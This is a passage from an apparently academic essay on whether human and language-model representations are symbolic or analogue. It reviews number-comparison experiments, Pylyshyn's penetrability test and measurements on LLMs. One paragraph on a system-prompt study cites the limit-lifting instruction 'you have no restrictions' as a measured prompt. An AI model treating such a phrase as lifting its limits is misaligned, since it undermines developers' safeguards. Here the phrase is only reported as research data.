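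The best compromise is different when people compare numbers. In a second task, people saw five red and five blue numbers, one at a time, and chose the colour with the higher average. Two values from a wide range are seldom close together, so extra precision makes a difference less often, and the best *n* grows only in proportion to √*w*. The error should therefore grow as *w* to the power 3/4, and this power fitted people's choices better than 1/2 or 1 did. For numbers between 35 and 65, people chose red 90 per cent of the time when its average was 7 higher, but for numbers between 10 and 90, its average had to be about 12.6 higher.

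The slider people used to give their answers could have caused part of the effect in the dot task. Its ends matched the range, so a narrow range left less room for error. Prat-Carrabin and Woodford found that models with no other source of variation fitted the data worse. They cite a similar experiment in which the slider stayed the same and the variance still rose with the range, and a brain-imaging study in which groups of number-sensitive neurons changed their precision with the range. The representation itself therefore seems to adapt to the range.

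Pylyshyn could object that this is a mechanical change, like a pupil widening in the dark, and not an inference from beliefs. His objection would be stronger if the adjustment depended only on the numbers people had recently seen. But it also differed between the two tasks in the way that their different rewards would make sensible, which suggests that it depends on goals too. (The comparison is not a clean one, because one task used dots and the other used series of numbers.)

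Expectations, like instructions about scanning speed, can change how someone uses an analogue representation without changing the representation itself. Imagine that someone's internal scale registers 72 dots, with a typical error of 6. If she expected about 60, give or take 6, she should give the scale and her expectation equal weight and answer 66. If she expected about 60, give or take 18, she should give the scale nine times as much weight as her expectation and answer 71. The scale registers 72 in both cases, but someone who saw only her answers could not tell whether her expectations had changed what the scale registered or how she used it.

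### Small numbers on the left

People who read from left to right usually respond faster to small numbers with the left hand and to large numbers with the right. This happens even when they only have to judge whether a digit is odd or even. Psychologists call this the SNARC effect (Spatial-Numerical Association of Response Codes). The traditional explanation is that people have a mental number line, an analogue representation on which larger numbers lie further to the right.

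The association changes with the range of numbers used. In 1993 Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues reported that people responded to 4 and 5 faster with the right hand when the digits ran from 0 to 5, but faster with the left when they ran from 4 to 9. Many psychologists concluded that only a number's position within the range matters. Roth, Caffier and colleagues (2025), in *One and only SNARC?*, point out that the 1993 experiment had only 12 participants, too few to support this conclusion. They repeated it online with 200 people and again found that position within the range mattered. They then tested 300 people with a lower range of 1, 2, 4 and 5 and a higher range of 4, 5, 7 and 8. This removed 0, which people seem to process differently from other digits, and gave the odd and even digits in each range the same average. This time a number's absolute size also had an effect.

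Instructions can reverse the association. *The Association of Number and Space Under Different Tasks* describes an experiment, published by Bächtold and colleagues in 1998, in which people who imagined a ruler showed the usual pattern and people who imagined a clock face showed the opposite one. The numbers 1 to 5 are on the right of a clock face, so the change is rationally connected to what people imagined, and the pattern is cognitively penetrable by Pylyshyn's test. But someone who believes in analogue representations can easily explain the reversal: people arranged the numbers around an imagined dial instead of along a line.

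The same results fit accounts without any line or dial. Krajcsi, Lengyel and Kojouharova (2016) suggest in *The Source of the Symbolic Numerical Distance and Size Effects* that the association could come from a network of concepts in which "large" and "small" interact with "left" and "right". Whether 5 counts as large depends on the other numbers in the task, and thinking of a clock could link "small" with "right". On another account, people hold the numbers in order in working memory and build the association during the task. Roth and colleagues found that the absolute size of a number makes a difference, which counts against the idea that people build the association entirely afresh each time. But the lasting part of the association could be a position on a line or just a habit of thinking of 8 as "large".

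### Symbols that ignore context

Symbolic representations can be completely insensitive to context. For example, a program might answer questions about walking distances by looking up the two places in a table, with entries such as "hut, well: 16" and "hut, tree: 10", and printing the number. If someone tells it that a flood has closed the path to the well, it still prints 16, because nothing in the program connects the news with the table.

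People may sometimes work in a similar way. *Dissociation of Size and Distance Effect in Numerical Magnitude Comparison* (Garsmeur, Morand and Knops, 2026) mentions the suggestion that when an experiment uses only a few numbers, people learn which response goes with each number and stop thinking about quantities. New information about the quantities would then have little effect on their responses, even though the numbers they see are symbols.

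A system's answers are sensitive to context because some process lets new information affect them. A system can have or lack such a process whether its representations are symbolic or analogue.

### Two programs with the same response times

The psychologist John Anderson gave a general argument for this kind of ambiguity in *Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery* (1978). He argued that behaviour can only test a representation together with the processes that use it. If one pairing fits the data, a theorist can mimic it with another that fits equally well, using a different representation and processes that make up for the difference.

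The construction requires a translation between the two representations that loses no information. Let *A* be the original representation, *F* the process that turns it into a response, and *T* the translation. In the rival theory, the representation is *T*(*A*), and the process reverses the translation to recover *A* and then applies *F*. The response to every stimulus is therefore *F*(*A*), as in the original theory.

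Programs that use different formats can also produce the same response times. One program might store an island as a grid of cells, with the hut in column 3 and the well in column 15 of the same row. To scan from the hut to the well, it moves a marker one cell every 50 milliseconds, so the 12 moves take 600 milliseconds. A second program might have no grid and store the hut as (3, 7) and the well as (15, 7). It subtracts 3 from 15 and waits for 12 steps of 50 milliseconds, which also takes 600 milliseconds. Both programs can also go faster, or jump straight to the well, if the user asks.

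The second program can also copy peculiarities of the first. Suppose a tree is at (9, 15) and the marker can move diagonally as quickly as sideways. The tree is 10 cells from the hut in a straight line, but the marker gets there in eight moves, six diagonal and two vertical. If the second program used the straight-line distance, its response would come two steps too late. Its programmer could correct this by setting the delay to the larger of the two coordinate differences (here 6 and 8).

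Anderson's critics, Pylyshyn among them, objected that a theory built this way may be much less plausible than the one it copies. Reversing a translation takes extra time and machinery. The grid program takes longer over a greater distance because it has more to do. The second program has already finished its calculation and is only waiting, and a theory that includes such a delay should explain it.

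Pylyshyn's account of map scanning offers an explanation, since people who take the task as a request to simulate a journey have a reason to let time pass. Pylyshyn also describes unpublished studies in which Ian Howard dropped metal rings behind a screen and asked people to catch them by poking a rod through a hole. Their timing showed that they expected the rings to fall at a constant speed, although falling objects accelerate. Someone who imagined a fall at a constant speed would take twice as long to imagine one from twice the height, whereas a real fall would take only about 1.4 times as long. A mistaken belief about speed would therefore be enough to make the imagined times rise smoothly with height.

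Anderson accepted that physiological evidence might decide between theories that behaviour cannot separate. If columns 8 and 9 of the grid stopped working, the first program could no longer scan from the hut to the well, even though both objects were still in place. The second program stores nothing about the empty land between them, so it has no part whose failure would naturally stop the scan. Similar evidence from a brain could favour one theory over another, provided researchers knew which activity carried the representation and which processes used it.

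### Comparing digits

In 1967 Robert Moyer and Thomas Landauer showed that people take longer to say which of two digits is larger when the digits are closer in value, so 5 and 6 take longer than 1 and 9. People doing this task have no journey to simulate and no obvious reason to wait. Many researchers have taken the delay, known as the distance effect, as evidence that people convert digits into analogue magnitudes before comparing them.

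People also show a size effect, comparing small digits faster than large ones the same distance apart. Both effects would follow if people perceived numbers in accordance with Weber's law. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026) explains that, under this law, the smallest difference a person can notice is a constant fraction of the magnitude, or Δ*m*/*m* = *k*. If *k* is 0.2, a person can only just tell 12 from 10, or 120 from 100. Moyer and Landauer proposed that the response time for comparing digits rises with log(*L*/(*L* − *S*)), where *L* is the larger number and *S* the smaller. With natural logarithms, this gives 0.12 for 1 and 9, 0.69 for 1 and 2, and 2.20 for 8 and 9.

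Efficient coding offers a reason why an analogue scale might obey Weber's law. Small numbers are more common than large ones, and the frequency of a number *m* is roughly proportional to 1/*m*. Numbers from 10 to 20 then come up about as often in total as numbers from 100 to 200, so an efficient scale would give both intervals the same length. A scale on which equal ratios take up equal lengths is logarithmic, and on such a scale 8 and 9 lie closer together than 1 and 2. (Cacioli reports similar compression inside language models.)

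Krajcsi and colleagues showed that separate symbols could produce both effects. They propose that people store digits as nodes in a network, much as they store words. Small digits are more common, and people process common symbols faster, which would explain the size effect. The distance effect may arise because people learn to associate each digit with "large" or "small". The digits 1 and 9 have very different associations, so it is easy to choose between them, while 5 and 6 have similar ones.

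Experiments with ordinary digits can hardly distinguish the two theories, because their predictions are so similar. When 18 students compared pairs of digits from 1 to 9, Moyer and Landauer's formula accounted for 88 per cent of the variation in average response times between pairs, and one version of the network theory for 89 per cent. Another analysis, which combined response times with errors, favoured the network theory, but Krajcsi and colleagues warn that its method is open to dispute.

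### New digits with controlled frequencies

To separate the theories, Krajcsi and colleagues taught people unfamiliar characters as new digits for 1 to 9, so they could control how often each digit appeared. For 14 people all the digits were equally common, and for another 13 small digits were more common than large ones, roughly as in everyday life. Both groups showed a distance effect, but only the second showed a significant size effect, taking about 39 milliseconds longer for each increase of 1 in the sum of the two digits.

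If people compared the digits on a fixed scale that obeyed Weber's law, both groups should have shown a size effect. The experiment was small, however, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the size effect in the equal-frequency group, −27 to 14 milliseconds, includes the effect of about 7 milliseconds the same team had measured with ordinary digits. But new digits seem to magnify these effects, since the distance effect was about two and a half times as large as with ordinary digits. If the size effect grew by the same factor, it would be about 18 milliseconds, just outside the interval. The difference between the two groups was also highly significant, so frequency almost certainly mattered.

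It is less certain that people connected the new characters with quantities. Krajcsi and colleagues tested whether people responded faster to a familiar digit after seeing a new character of similar value. In the equal-frequency group, this effect fell just short of statistical significance. If people had only memorised the order of the characters, as they might with an unfamiliar alphabet, they might not have used an analogue system for quantities.

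Efficient coding raises a more basic problem, because the experiment tests only an analogue scale that ignores frequency. In Prat-Carrabin and Woodford's model, the precision of the scale depends on how common each number is. If all the numbers in a range are equally common, the scale represents them equally precisely, which produces a distance effect but no size effect. If small numbers are more common, the scale represents them more precisely, and a size effect appears. Krajcsi and colleagues found both patterns, so their results are strong evidence against a fixed analogue scale for the new digits, but not against one that adapts to how often people see each digit.

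*Symbolic Numerical Distance Effect Does Not Reflect the Difference between Numbers* (Krajcsi and Kojouharova, 2017) reports a follow-up experiment in which 19 people learned new characters for only 1, 2, 3, 7, 8 and 9. If the distance effect comes from learned associations with "large" and "small", 3 and 7 should behave like neighbours, even though their values are four units apart. In this set, 1 is never the larger digit, 2 is larger in 20 per cent of its comparisons, 3 in 40 per cent and 7 in 60 per cent, so the step from 3 to 7 is no bigger than the others. The association theory accounted for 79 per cent of the variation in average response times, and the value theory for 54 per cent. Each theory accounted for 71 per cent of the variation in error rates.

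The response times suggest that people compared the digits by rank instead of by value, but this doesn't settle whether the representation is symbolic. The strength of a digit's association with "large" rises steadily from the lowest digit to the highest, so on the covariation definition these strengths are an analogue representation of rank, even though the nodes are discrete.

Researchers have classified the same model as both analogue and symbolic. Tom Verguts and colleagues built a neural network that compares digits. It has a row of units in which each number activates its own unit most strongly and the neighbouring units less. They described this representation as analogue, but Krajcsi and colleagues suggest that it is a discrete symbolic network in which activation spreads from one node to the next. The model makes the same predictions under either description.

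### The same tests with dots

Nearly everyone in this debate agrees that people use an analogue representation to compare clouds of dots. In *Different sources of the numerical comparison size effect*, Krajcsi and Kojouharova (2026) therefore tried the same manipulations with dots. They first left a gap in the middle of the range, using only 5, 10, 15, 35, 40 and 45 dots. This time the actual numbers accounted for 62 per cent of the variation in average response times, compared with 44 per cent for their ranks. People treated the gap between 15 and 35 dots as a large difference, whereas they had treated the gap between the new digits as a single step.

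The other manipulation varied how often each number of dots appeared. The experimenters divided 61 people into three groups, one that saw small numbers more often, one that saw large numbers more often, and one that saw all numbers equally often. The size effect in response times was largest in the group that mostly saw small numbers and smallest in the group that mostly saw large ones, though it never disappeared. The experimenters detected no change in errors or in the distance effect, and the influence of frequency faded during the session. With digits, frequency had affected errors as well as response times, and its influence had not faded.

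Krajcsi and Kojouharova argue that a change in the analogue scale would have altered the distance effect too, so frequency must have acted through some additional mechanism. For instance, people may need less evidence before responding to a familiar display. The argument relies on finding no significant differences between groups of only 16 to 24 people, and even the change in the size effect was only modestly significant. But if the change is real, frequency can affect response times in a task that depends on an analogue representation, so a frequency effect is not enough to show that a representation is symbolic.

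Garsmeur and colleagues looked instead at differences between people. If a single analogue scale causes both effects, people with a strong distance effect should also have a strong size effect. Response times fall with distance and rise with size, so the two effects should be negatively correlated. In three experiments, they found this correlation for dots but generally not for written numbers. In the last experiment, with 41 people, the correlation was −0.32 for dots and 0.14 for decimals, although the confidence intervals overlapped.

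However, some participants individually showed both effects when they compared single digits, and among them the two effects were strongly correlated. Garsmeur and colleagues suggest that some people may use the analogue system for written numbers while most do not. They also acknowledge that their measurements of the size effect were not very reliable, which would make any correlation harder to find. The experiments make it likely that most people compare dots and digits by different processes, but they are weaker evidence that people represent them in different formats.

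### How far a context effect should change the odds

Finding a context effect changes the odds between symbolic and analogue formats only slightly if the effect is likely under either one. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a symbolic system has a 0.8 probability of changing its answers with the context, an analogue system has a 0.6 probability, and the two formats are equally likely at the start. Out of 100 symbolic and 100 analogue systems, 80 and 60 would show the effect. The probability that a system showing it is symbolic is therefore 80 out of 140, or about 57 per cent, up from 50 per cent.

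With the same figures, finding no effect would be more informative. The effect would be absent in 20 of the symbolic systems and 40 of the analogue ones, so the probability of a symbolic code would fall to 33 per cent.

The figure of 0.6 is an average over the processes that might accompany an analogue code, so the implications of a context effect depend heavily on which of those processes are plausible. For example, half of the analogue systems might adapt to context and show the effect with probability 0.9, while the other half are fixed and show it with probability 0.3. If other evidence ruled out the adaptable kind but left the odds between the two formats even, a context effect would raise the probability of a symbolic code to 73 per cent, because symbolic systems show the effect with probability 0.8 and the remaining analogue systems with probability only 0.3. If the evidence ruled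 out the fixed kind instead, the same effect would lower the probability of a symbolic code to 47 per cent.

Collecting more context effects may not help. If each effect has a probability of 0.8 under a symbolic code and 0.6 under an analogue one, five independent effects would raise the probability of a symbolic code to 81 per cent. But an analogue system that adapts in one test will probably adapt in the others. If, as before, half of the analogue systems are adaptable and half are fixed, a fixed system would almost never show all five effects. An adaptable system would show them 59 per cent of the time, and a symbolic one 33 per cent. The probability of a symbolic code would then be about 53 per cent, which is lower than after a single effect.

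## Applying the test to a trained neural network

How much a context effect reveals about representational format depends on which parts of a system are fixed and which can change. Pylyshyn treated functional architecture as fixed and beliefs as changeable, and his evidence came from response times. In a trained neural network, it is unclear which parts should count as fixed, and nothing corresponds exactly to a response time.

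### Fixed weights that contain knowledge

Training changes a network's weights but not its design, which includes its number of layers and the way attention combines vectors. The weights then stay fixed in ordinary use. Either the design alone or the design together with the weights could count as the network's functional architecture.

Pylyshyn's premise that an analogue medium belongs to the architecture makes sense for a trained network only if the architecture includes the weights. Two networks of the same design can do quite different things, depending on their weights. Nobody deliberately builds an analogue medium into a language model, so if a model has one, it developed in the weights during training.

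His inference still works on this reading. If a pattern of answers changes when only the prompt changes, the weights alone cannot explain it. But the weights alone cannot explain anything a language model does, because they produce nothing until the network applies them to an input.

A pattern that stays the same when the prompt changes is harder to interpret, because the weights also store what the model learned in training, and a prompt does not alter them. Suppose a model has learned from thousands of stories that longer journeys take more time. If a user asks it to imagine a speck that crosses any distance in an instant, it may still say that the speck takes longer to reach the far side of the island than a nearer point. An analogue medium might produce this effect, but so could entrenched knowledge. Phobias raise the same difficulty in people, but in a network it arises for everything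 the model learned in training.

Further training might remove the entrenched knowledge, but it would not show which of the two explanations is correct, because changing the weights could alter an analogue medium as easily as a belief.

### Can a language model have tacit knowledge?

Pylyshyn's explanation of map scanning applies only to systems that have tacit knowledge. Budding (2025) argues in *What Do Large Language Models Know?* that language models can have it, using a definition by the philosopher Martin Davies. On this definition, tacit knowledge requires more than behaviour that fits a rule. If a network correctly sorts pictures of cats and dogs, its behaviour might fit both "pointy ears mean cat" and "slitted pupils mean cat", so the behaviour doesn't show which rule the network uses, if either. But the system doesn't need to have the rule written down in a database, as some older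 AI programs did.

Davies's main requirement is that a single internal mechanism produces a family of related answers. A model with tacit knowledge of where the Eiffel Tower stands would use the same mechanism for every prompt that depends on this fact. A model that had memorised each sentence separately might give the same answers without a shared mechanism.

Budding's evidence comes from a 2022 study by Kevin Meng and colleagues. They changed weights in the language model GPT-J to replace one fact with another, for example to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The new fact usually carried over to other wordings of the prompt, and most unrelated facts stayed the same. We would expect this if the edit had changed a shared mechanism, but not if the model had memorised each sentence separately.

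Davies denied that networks with distributed representations could meet his definition. He also required all inputs about the same thing to share an identical property, but a network's vector for "coffee" differs between "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee". Budding relaxes this requirement, so that inputs with similar meanings only need vectors that are close together.

Budding acknowledges several weaknesses in the evidence. Some edits failed to carry over, and some affected unrelated facts. Peter Hase and colleagues later found that edits elsewhere in the network worked about as well, so it is uncertain where the model stores a fact, or whether it stores it in one place. GPT-J is also an early model. Finally, philosophers disagree about whether a mechanism of this kind counts as knowledge.

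Even if Budding is right, a shared mechanism could hold its information in either a symbolic or an analogue format. Pylyshyn's explanation also requires knowledge of how a journey's duration grows with its length, which is unlike knowing which city a tower is in. But the edits show that changing a few weights can change a fact in the network's outputs, which makes it hard to treat the weights as pure mechanism.

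### Four ways a prompt can change an answer

Apart from any randomness in choosing tokens, the prompt is all that differs between one use of a language model and the next. Almost every output therefore depends on context, and this dependence alone can't favour either format. What matters is why the answer changes. Suppose that a model normally gives the distance by road between two towns as 40 kilometres:

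| Type of change | Change to the prompt | Possible new answer |
|---|---|---|
| New content | A closed bridge adds a detour of 25 kilometres | 65 |
| New question | The user asks for the distance in miles | 25 |
| Adaptation to examples | The prompt includes other distances, all rounded to the nearest 50 | 50 |
| Irrelevant wording | The question is in capital letters | 45 |

The closed-bridge example is the clearest case of cognitive penetrability, because the new answer follows from the new information. The answer in miles also follows rationally from the prompt, but it reports the same distance in a different unit.

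The effect of the examples is ambiguous. The model may have inferred that the user wants round numbers, in which case it is answering a different question. Or the examples may have adjusted an internal scale, much as people estimated numbers of dots less precisely when the range of numbers was wider. Capital letters have no bearing on distance, so an answer that changes with them is not cognitively penetrable in Pylyshyn's sense. The same is true of a person's responses when bad news slows them.

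Irrelevant changes to a prompt can have large effects. De Langis, Park and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, gave six language models five classic psychological tasks, with 30 versions of the prompt for each task. The versions combined three paraphrases of the instructions with ten layouts that differed in punctuation, spacing and capital letters. These differences reversed the ranking of some models. When either Qwen2-7B or Llama-3.1-8B led the other by at least ten percentage points in accuracy on one version, there was a 16 per cent chance that the trailing model would lead by at least ten points on another.

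The same models sometimes failed to use information they needed. In the Wisconsin card sorting task, a player sorts cards by colour, shape or number of symbols, and must work out the rule from being told whether each choice was right. In this experiment, the rule changed after 10 to 15 cards. People usually discover a new rule within about two cards and get 70 to 80 per cent of the answers right. The models got between 27 and 44 per cent right and did not improve with more cards under the same rule, even though the instructions included a warning that the rule would change.

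New information had little effect on how the models sorted cards, but nobody would conclude from this that they sorted them in an analogue medium. De Langis and colleagues relate the result to an earlier finding that language models tend to give prior beliefs more weight than observations. (The models date from 2024 and had to answer without writing out any reasoning, so newer systems may do better.) To show that a model's answers depend on relevant information, an experimenter would therefore need to try many wordings and check that new content changes the answers more than new punctuation does.

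### Measuring changes in activations

Researchers can also look for context effects inside a network. In *The System Prompt Illusion*, Usama and Chang (2026) studied system prompts, the instructions a developer places before the user's text. They ran 100 queries on 17 language models, each query once with each of 20 system prompts and once with none, and recorded the activation vectors at every layer.

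Usama and Chang compared the vectors using centred kernel alignment (CKA). CKA equals 1 if the vectors from two runs form the same arrangement in activation space, and 0 if the arrangements have nothing in common. Two arrangements count as the same even if one is a rotated, mirrored or uniformly enlarged copy of the other. They counted a layer as changed if its average CKA fell below 0.95. In the 14 smaller models, prompts that gave the model a persona, such as a Shakespearean actor, changed about 50 per cent of layers. Prompts about the format of the answer changed 45 per cent, and safety instructions changed 7 per cent.

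The changed layers also affected what the models wrote. For ten programming queries, Usama and Chang replaced the activations in some layers with those from a run without a system prompt. In 16 of the 17 models, replacing the five most changed layers altered the output more than replacing the five least changed ones.

These results don't show which format the network uses, because new information should change activations in both symbolic and analogue systems. For example, when a distance changes from 40 to 65 kilometres, an analogue layer moves its vector along a line, while a symbolic layer replaces one vector with another. Usama and Chang acknowledge that CKA measures similarity without identifying which features change.

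CKA can even miss a change of content. In the earlier example of a scrambled code, the vector for 40 was (1, −1) and the vector for 41 was (−1, 1). If a prompt made the two units swap their activations for every distance, the vector for 40 would become the old vector for 41. But the whole arrangement would be a mirror image of the original, so CKA would still be exactly 1.

In a similar case from the same study, safety instructions and the opposite instruction, "you have no restrictions", had almost the same effect on CKA from layer to layer, with an average correlation of 0.997. Usama and Chang conclude that the two kinds of instruction use near-identical computational pathways. But similar amounts of change in the same layers don't show that the changes are the same. If this measure doesn't distinguish opposite instructions, it probably can't distinguish symbolic representations from analogue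 ones either.

### Why computing time is a poor response time

A standard transformer puts every token through the same number of layers. Llama-3.1-70B, for example, uses all 80 of its layers whether the question is easy or hard. The delay a user notices depends on the hardware, the number of other users and the length of the text. If a model took longer to answer about a distant landmark than a near one, the most likely reason would be that it had processed more tokens.

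Researchers therefore need a substitute and a reason to think it corresponds to human response times. In *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026) call the assumption of such a correspondence a linking hypothesis. They warn that a close match between models and people under one linking hypothesis may weaken or disappear under another.

### Counting reasoning tokens

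Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and the number of tokens in these steps varies by problem. Andrea de Varda and colleagues compared this number with human response times in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (2025). According to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*, they counted tokens because processing time depends more on hardware than on how much work a model does on a problem.

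People and models worked on the same seven types of problem, including arithmetic and puzzles with coloured grids. For the model DeepSeek-R1, the correlation between the number of tokens it generated and human response times averaged 0.57 within each type. The correlation between types was 0.97, though it was calculated from only seven averages.

Question length could explain part of such a correlation, since people take more time to read longer questions and models may write more about them. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.67 between question length and human response times. Token counts still predicted human times after a statistical correction for length. But *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) found no general correspondence between token counts and human times in a task with 50 made-up words, although o4-mini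 did use more tokens for items that took people longer.

Some critics suspected that models had learned to write at length, whatever the problem. Hu and Wang (2026) tested this in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* with two models and several kinds of arithmetic problem. In 47 of 48 comparisons, the models used more tokens for the harder kind, such as sums with three numbers instead of two. Carrying slowed people significantly when sums were in digits but not when they were in words, and the larger model's token counts showed a similar difference. Verbosity alone would not easily explain this.

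Hu and Wang also varied a setting meant to control how much a model reasons. The match with human times stayed almost the same, but so did the number of tokens in most tasks. By their own standard, we can learn little from an unchanged match if the setting barely changes the length of the reasoning.

Token counts are therefore a reasonable measure of difficulty for some tasks, but they don't show whether a model's representations are symbolic or analogue. Carrying is a step in a procedure for manipulating digits, so a model that writes out the procedure will use more tokens when it has to carry. A model could also write more when comparing analogue magnitudes that are hard to tell apart. De Varda and colleagues attribute the correlation to the demands of the problems. They don't take it as evidence that people and models use the same algorithm, and they leave open whether the two use similar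 representations.

The number of tokens also depends on how a model learned to reason. Hu and Wang cite an earlier experiment with models trained to imitate other models' written reasoning. They still reasoned at length, but the average correlation between their token counts and human response times was only 0.34, compared with 0.64 for the models they imitated. If reasoning length is partly a learned habit, it is more like the time that Pylyshyn's participants chose to let pass than the speed of a fixed mechanism.

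### The layer at which an answer settles

Another substitute uses the layer at which the right answer emerges, which may be later for harder questions even though all the layers always run. Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025), in *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, tested this idea with 18 language models and two vision models. At each layer, they applied the step that normally turns the last layer's vector into probabilities, to see which answer the model would favour if it stopped there.

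For questions with a right and a wrong alternative, they defined the "time to decision" as the layer at which the model begins to prefer the right answer consistently. (Their formula takes the largest layer number that meets the condition, which would always be the last layer, but their description in words makes it clear that they meant the smallest.) If a model with 40 layers favoured Chicago as the capital of Illinois up to layer 26, and Springfield from layer 27 onwards, its time to decision would be 27.

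Questions with a tempting wrong answer, such as this one, generally took more layers than questions without one. For many but not all combinations of model and task, measures based on all the layers also improved predictions of people's accuracy and response times over those based only on the model's final probabilities. Larger models did not always predict human behaviour better. A second method of reading the intermediate layers gave similar results for the models where it was available.

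The settling layer has one advantage over reasoning tokens, because a model can't delay its answer by writing more. Like reasoning tokens, though, it measures difficulty. A comparison might settle late because two analogue magnitudes are close, or because two symbols have similar associations. Hu and colleagues looked for signs of competition between answers, and their results do not depend on the answers' format.

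### A hypothetical map-scanning test

A hypothetical experiment shows how these measures might work. A prompt gives a reasoning model the positions of several landmarks on an island and asks for the direction from one to another, such as from the hut to the well. Some pairs of landmarks are 4 units apart and others 16. All coordinates have two digits, so greater distances do not require longer numerals.

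In the flying version, the prompt asks the model to imagine a speck flying from the hut to the well and to answer when it arrives. In the switching version, a light at the hut goes out at the same moment as one at the well comes on. The experimenter counts the model's reasoning tokens and also uses several control prompts:

- Thirty rewordings of each version show how much the counts vary with irrelevant wording.
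- An extra sentence about the paper on which the map is printed shows the effect of additional text.
- A request for the direction in degrees instead of compass points shows the effect of changing the question.
- A question about whether the well is on the map at all shows whether distance matters when the task does not require it.

Suppose that the controls rule out wording and length as explanations. The main results might then follow one of three patterns:

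| Tokens in the flying version (4 units, 16 units) | Tokens in the switching version (4 units, 16 units) | Symbolic explanation | Analogue explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 100 | 100, 100 | The model calculates the direction from the coordinates | The model reads the direction from two analogue positions in one step |
| 120, 180 | 100, 100 | The model narrates a journey when the prompt describes one | The model moves through intermediate positions when the prompt describes movement |
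| 120, 180 | 120, 180 | Training has given the model a habit of narrating every journey | The model always moves through intermediate positions |

The middle pattern is cognitively penetrable, since distance matters only when the prompt involves imagining something travelling. It matches the effect of distance that Kosslyn found in people and the absence of that effect in Pylyshyn's experiment with lights. But it would barely help us tell whether the model's format is symbolic or analogue. Language models learn from a lot of writing about journeys, so we would expect many of them to narrate a flight when prompted to, whichever format they use for positions.

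The bottom pattern would count against the view that the model moves through analogue positions only when prompted to. It would not rule out a symbolic model, because a habit learned in training can persist despite a prompt, just as a fixed mechanism can. The top pattern would count against any account in which the model must cross the space between the landmarks, but a model can have an analogue representation without having to cross that space.

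The experimenter could also rule out narration by making the model answer with a single token, and then find the layer at which the answer settles. If answers settled later for pairs 16 units apart, the model might be moving through analogue positions from layer to layer or counting symbolically from one coordinate to the other. If they settled earlier, the result would resemble the distance effect, which Krajcsi and colleagues showed can arise from separate symbols as well as from analogue magnitudes.

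## How language models represent numbers when the context changes

The same digits can express a quantity, as in "911 kilograms", or serve as a label, as in the American emergency number 911. Language models learn from both uses, and often only the surrounding words distinguish them. This makes numbers convenient for testing whether context-sensitive outputs reveal the format of internal representations. An experimenter can switch between the two uses by changing a single word, and can calculate exactly how close any two numbers are, both as quantities and as strings of characters.

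### Close in value or close in spelling

As a string of digits, 331 is more similar to 231 than to 357, but it is closer in value to 357. Edit distance measures the similarity between strings as the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. Turning 331 into 231 takes one substitution, and turning it into 357 takes two.

Psychologists have used a log-linear distance, *d* = 1 − exp(−|log *x* − log *y*|), to measure how close two numbers are in value. For positive numbers, this equals 1 minus the smaller number divided by the larger, so it depends on their ratio, as Weber's law would suggest. The distance from 331 to 231 is 1 − 231/331, or 0.30, while the distance from 331 to 357 is 0.07.

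*What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* (Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2025) uses both distances to study six language models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3, Mixtral-8x22B and two sizes of Llama 3.1. Each model rated the similarity of every pair of numbers from 0 to 999 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers then repeated this with a label around each number, either int() or str(). In the programming language Python, int() turns its contents into a whole number and str() turns them into a string of characters.

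The table shows how much of the variation in the ratings each distance explained, averaged over the six models. A value of 1 would mean that the distance explained all of the variation.

| Label in the prompt | Log-linear distance alone | Edit distance alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.61 | 0.21 | 0.73 |
| int() | 0.65 | 0.16 | 0.72 |
| str() | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.62 |

The first two columns add up to more than the third because numbers that are close in value often share digits, so the two distances overlap. Once value is accounted for, edit distance adds 0.12 without a label, 0.08 with int() and 0.21 with str() (the third column minus the first). Both labels therefore shifted the ratings in the direction their meaning suggests, which makes the ratings cognitively penetrable in Pylyshyn's sense.

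Value was still a better predictor than spelling after str(). This may be partly because the prompt still asked how similar "the two numbers" were and put "Number" before each one. Taken as a whole, the prompt gave the model reasons to consider both value and spelling.

Marjieh and colleagues used one wording for each condition and normally ran it once, with the model always giving its most probable answer. When they let the models answer more randomly, the new ratings without a label had correlations of 0.79 to 0.96 with the old ones. The ratings are therefore fairly stable from run to run, but it is less clear how much they would change across 30 paraphrases of the question.

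### The same numbers in base 4

Another way to separate a number's value from its digits is to write it in another base. In base 4, for example, 331 becomes 11023 (one 256, one 64, no 16s, two 4s and three 1s). A model that rated similarity purely from a magnitude independent of notation would give the same ratings in both bases.

Marjieh and colleagues give exact figures for two models, and the figures for both changed with the context. For Llama-3.1-70b, log-linear distance, which compares numbers by value, explained 0.78 of the variation in ordinary notation but 0.34 in base 4. The share explained by edit distance, which compares numbers by spelling, rose from 0.11 to 0.37. GPT-4o showed a smaller shift in the same direction, from 0.43 to 0.30 for log-linear distance and from 0.36 to 0.43 for edit distance.

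This does not show that the models lacked a magnitude for these numbers. A model has to convert 11023 into a value before a magnitude can affect its rating, and it may be bad at converting. It might also treat the string as eleven thousand and twenty-three despite the instruction, in which case its ratings could depend on a different magnitude from the one the researchers used to calculate the distances.

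### A choice with a right answer

Similarity ratings have no correct answers, so Marjieh and colleagues also set a task with correct answers. A model is given a target concentration for a compound, for example 785 parts per million, and must choose the more similar of two test tubes, one at 685 and the other at 791. The second is correct because it is closer in value, but the first shares more digits with the target. The researchers built 6,474 such problems with three-digit numbers and 9,995 with five-digit numbers, and tested each with the tubes in both orders.

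Llama-3.1-8b chose the tube with the similar spelling 37 per cent of the time for three-digit numbers and 47 per cent for five-digit ones. The larger Llama-3.1-70b did so 11 and 19 per cent of the time, and GPT-4o almost never, with 0.02 and 0.41 per cent. (Every problem was designed to mislead, so these are not estimates of how often the models would go wrong in a laboratory.)

Surprisingly, Llama-3.1-70b chose the wrong tube more often than GPT-4o, even though GPT-4o's similarity ratings depended much more on spelling. A model's similarity ratings therefore seem to be a poor guide to how it handles quantities when the question is clear. All six models date from 2024 or earlier and answered without writing out any reasoning. The researchers acknowledge that writing out reasoning could change how a model judges similarity.

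### Similarity without instructions

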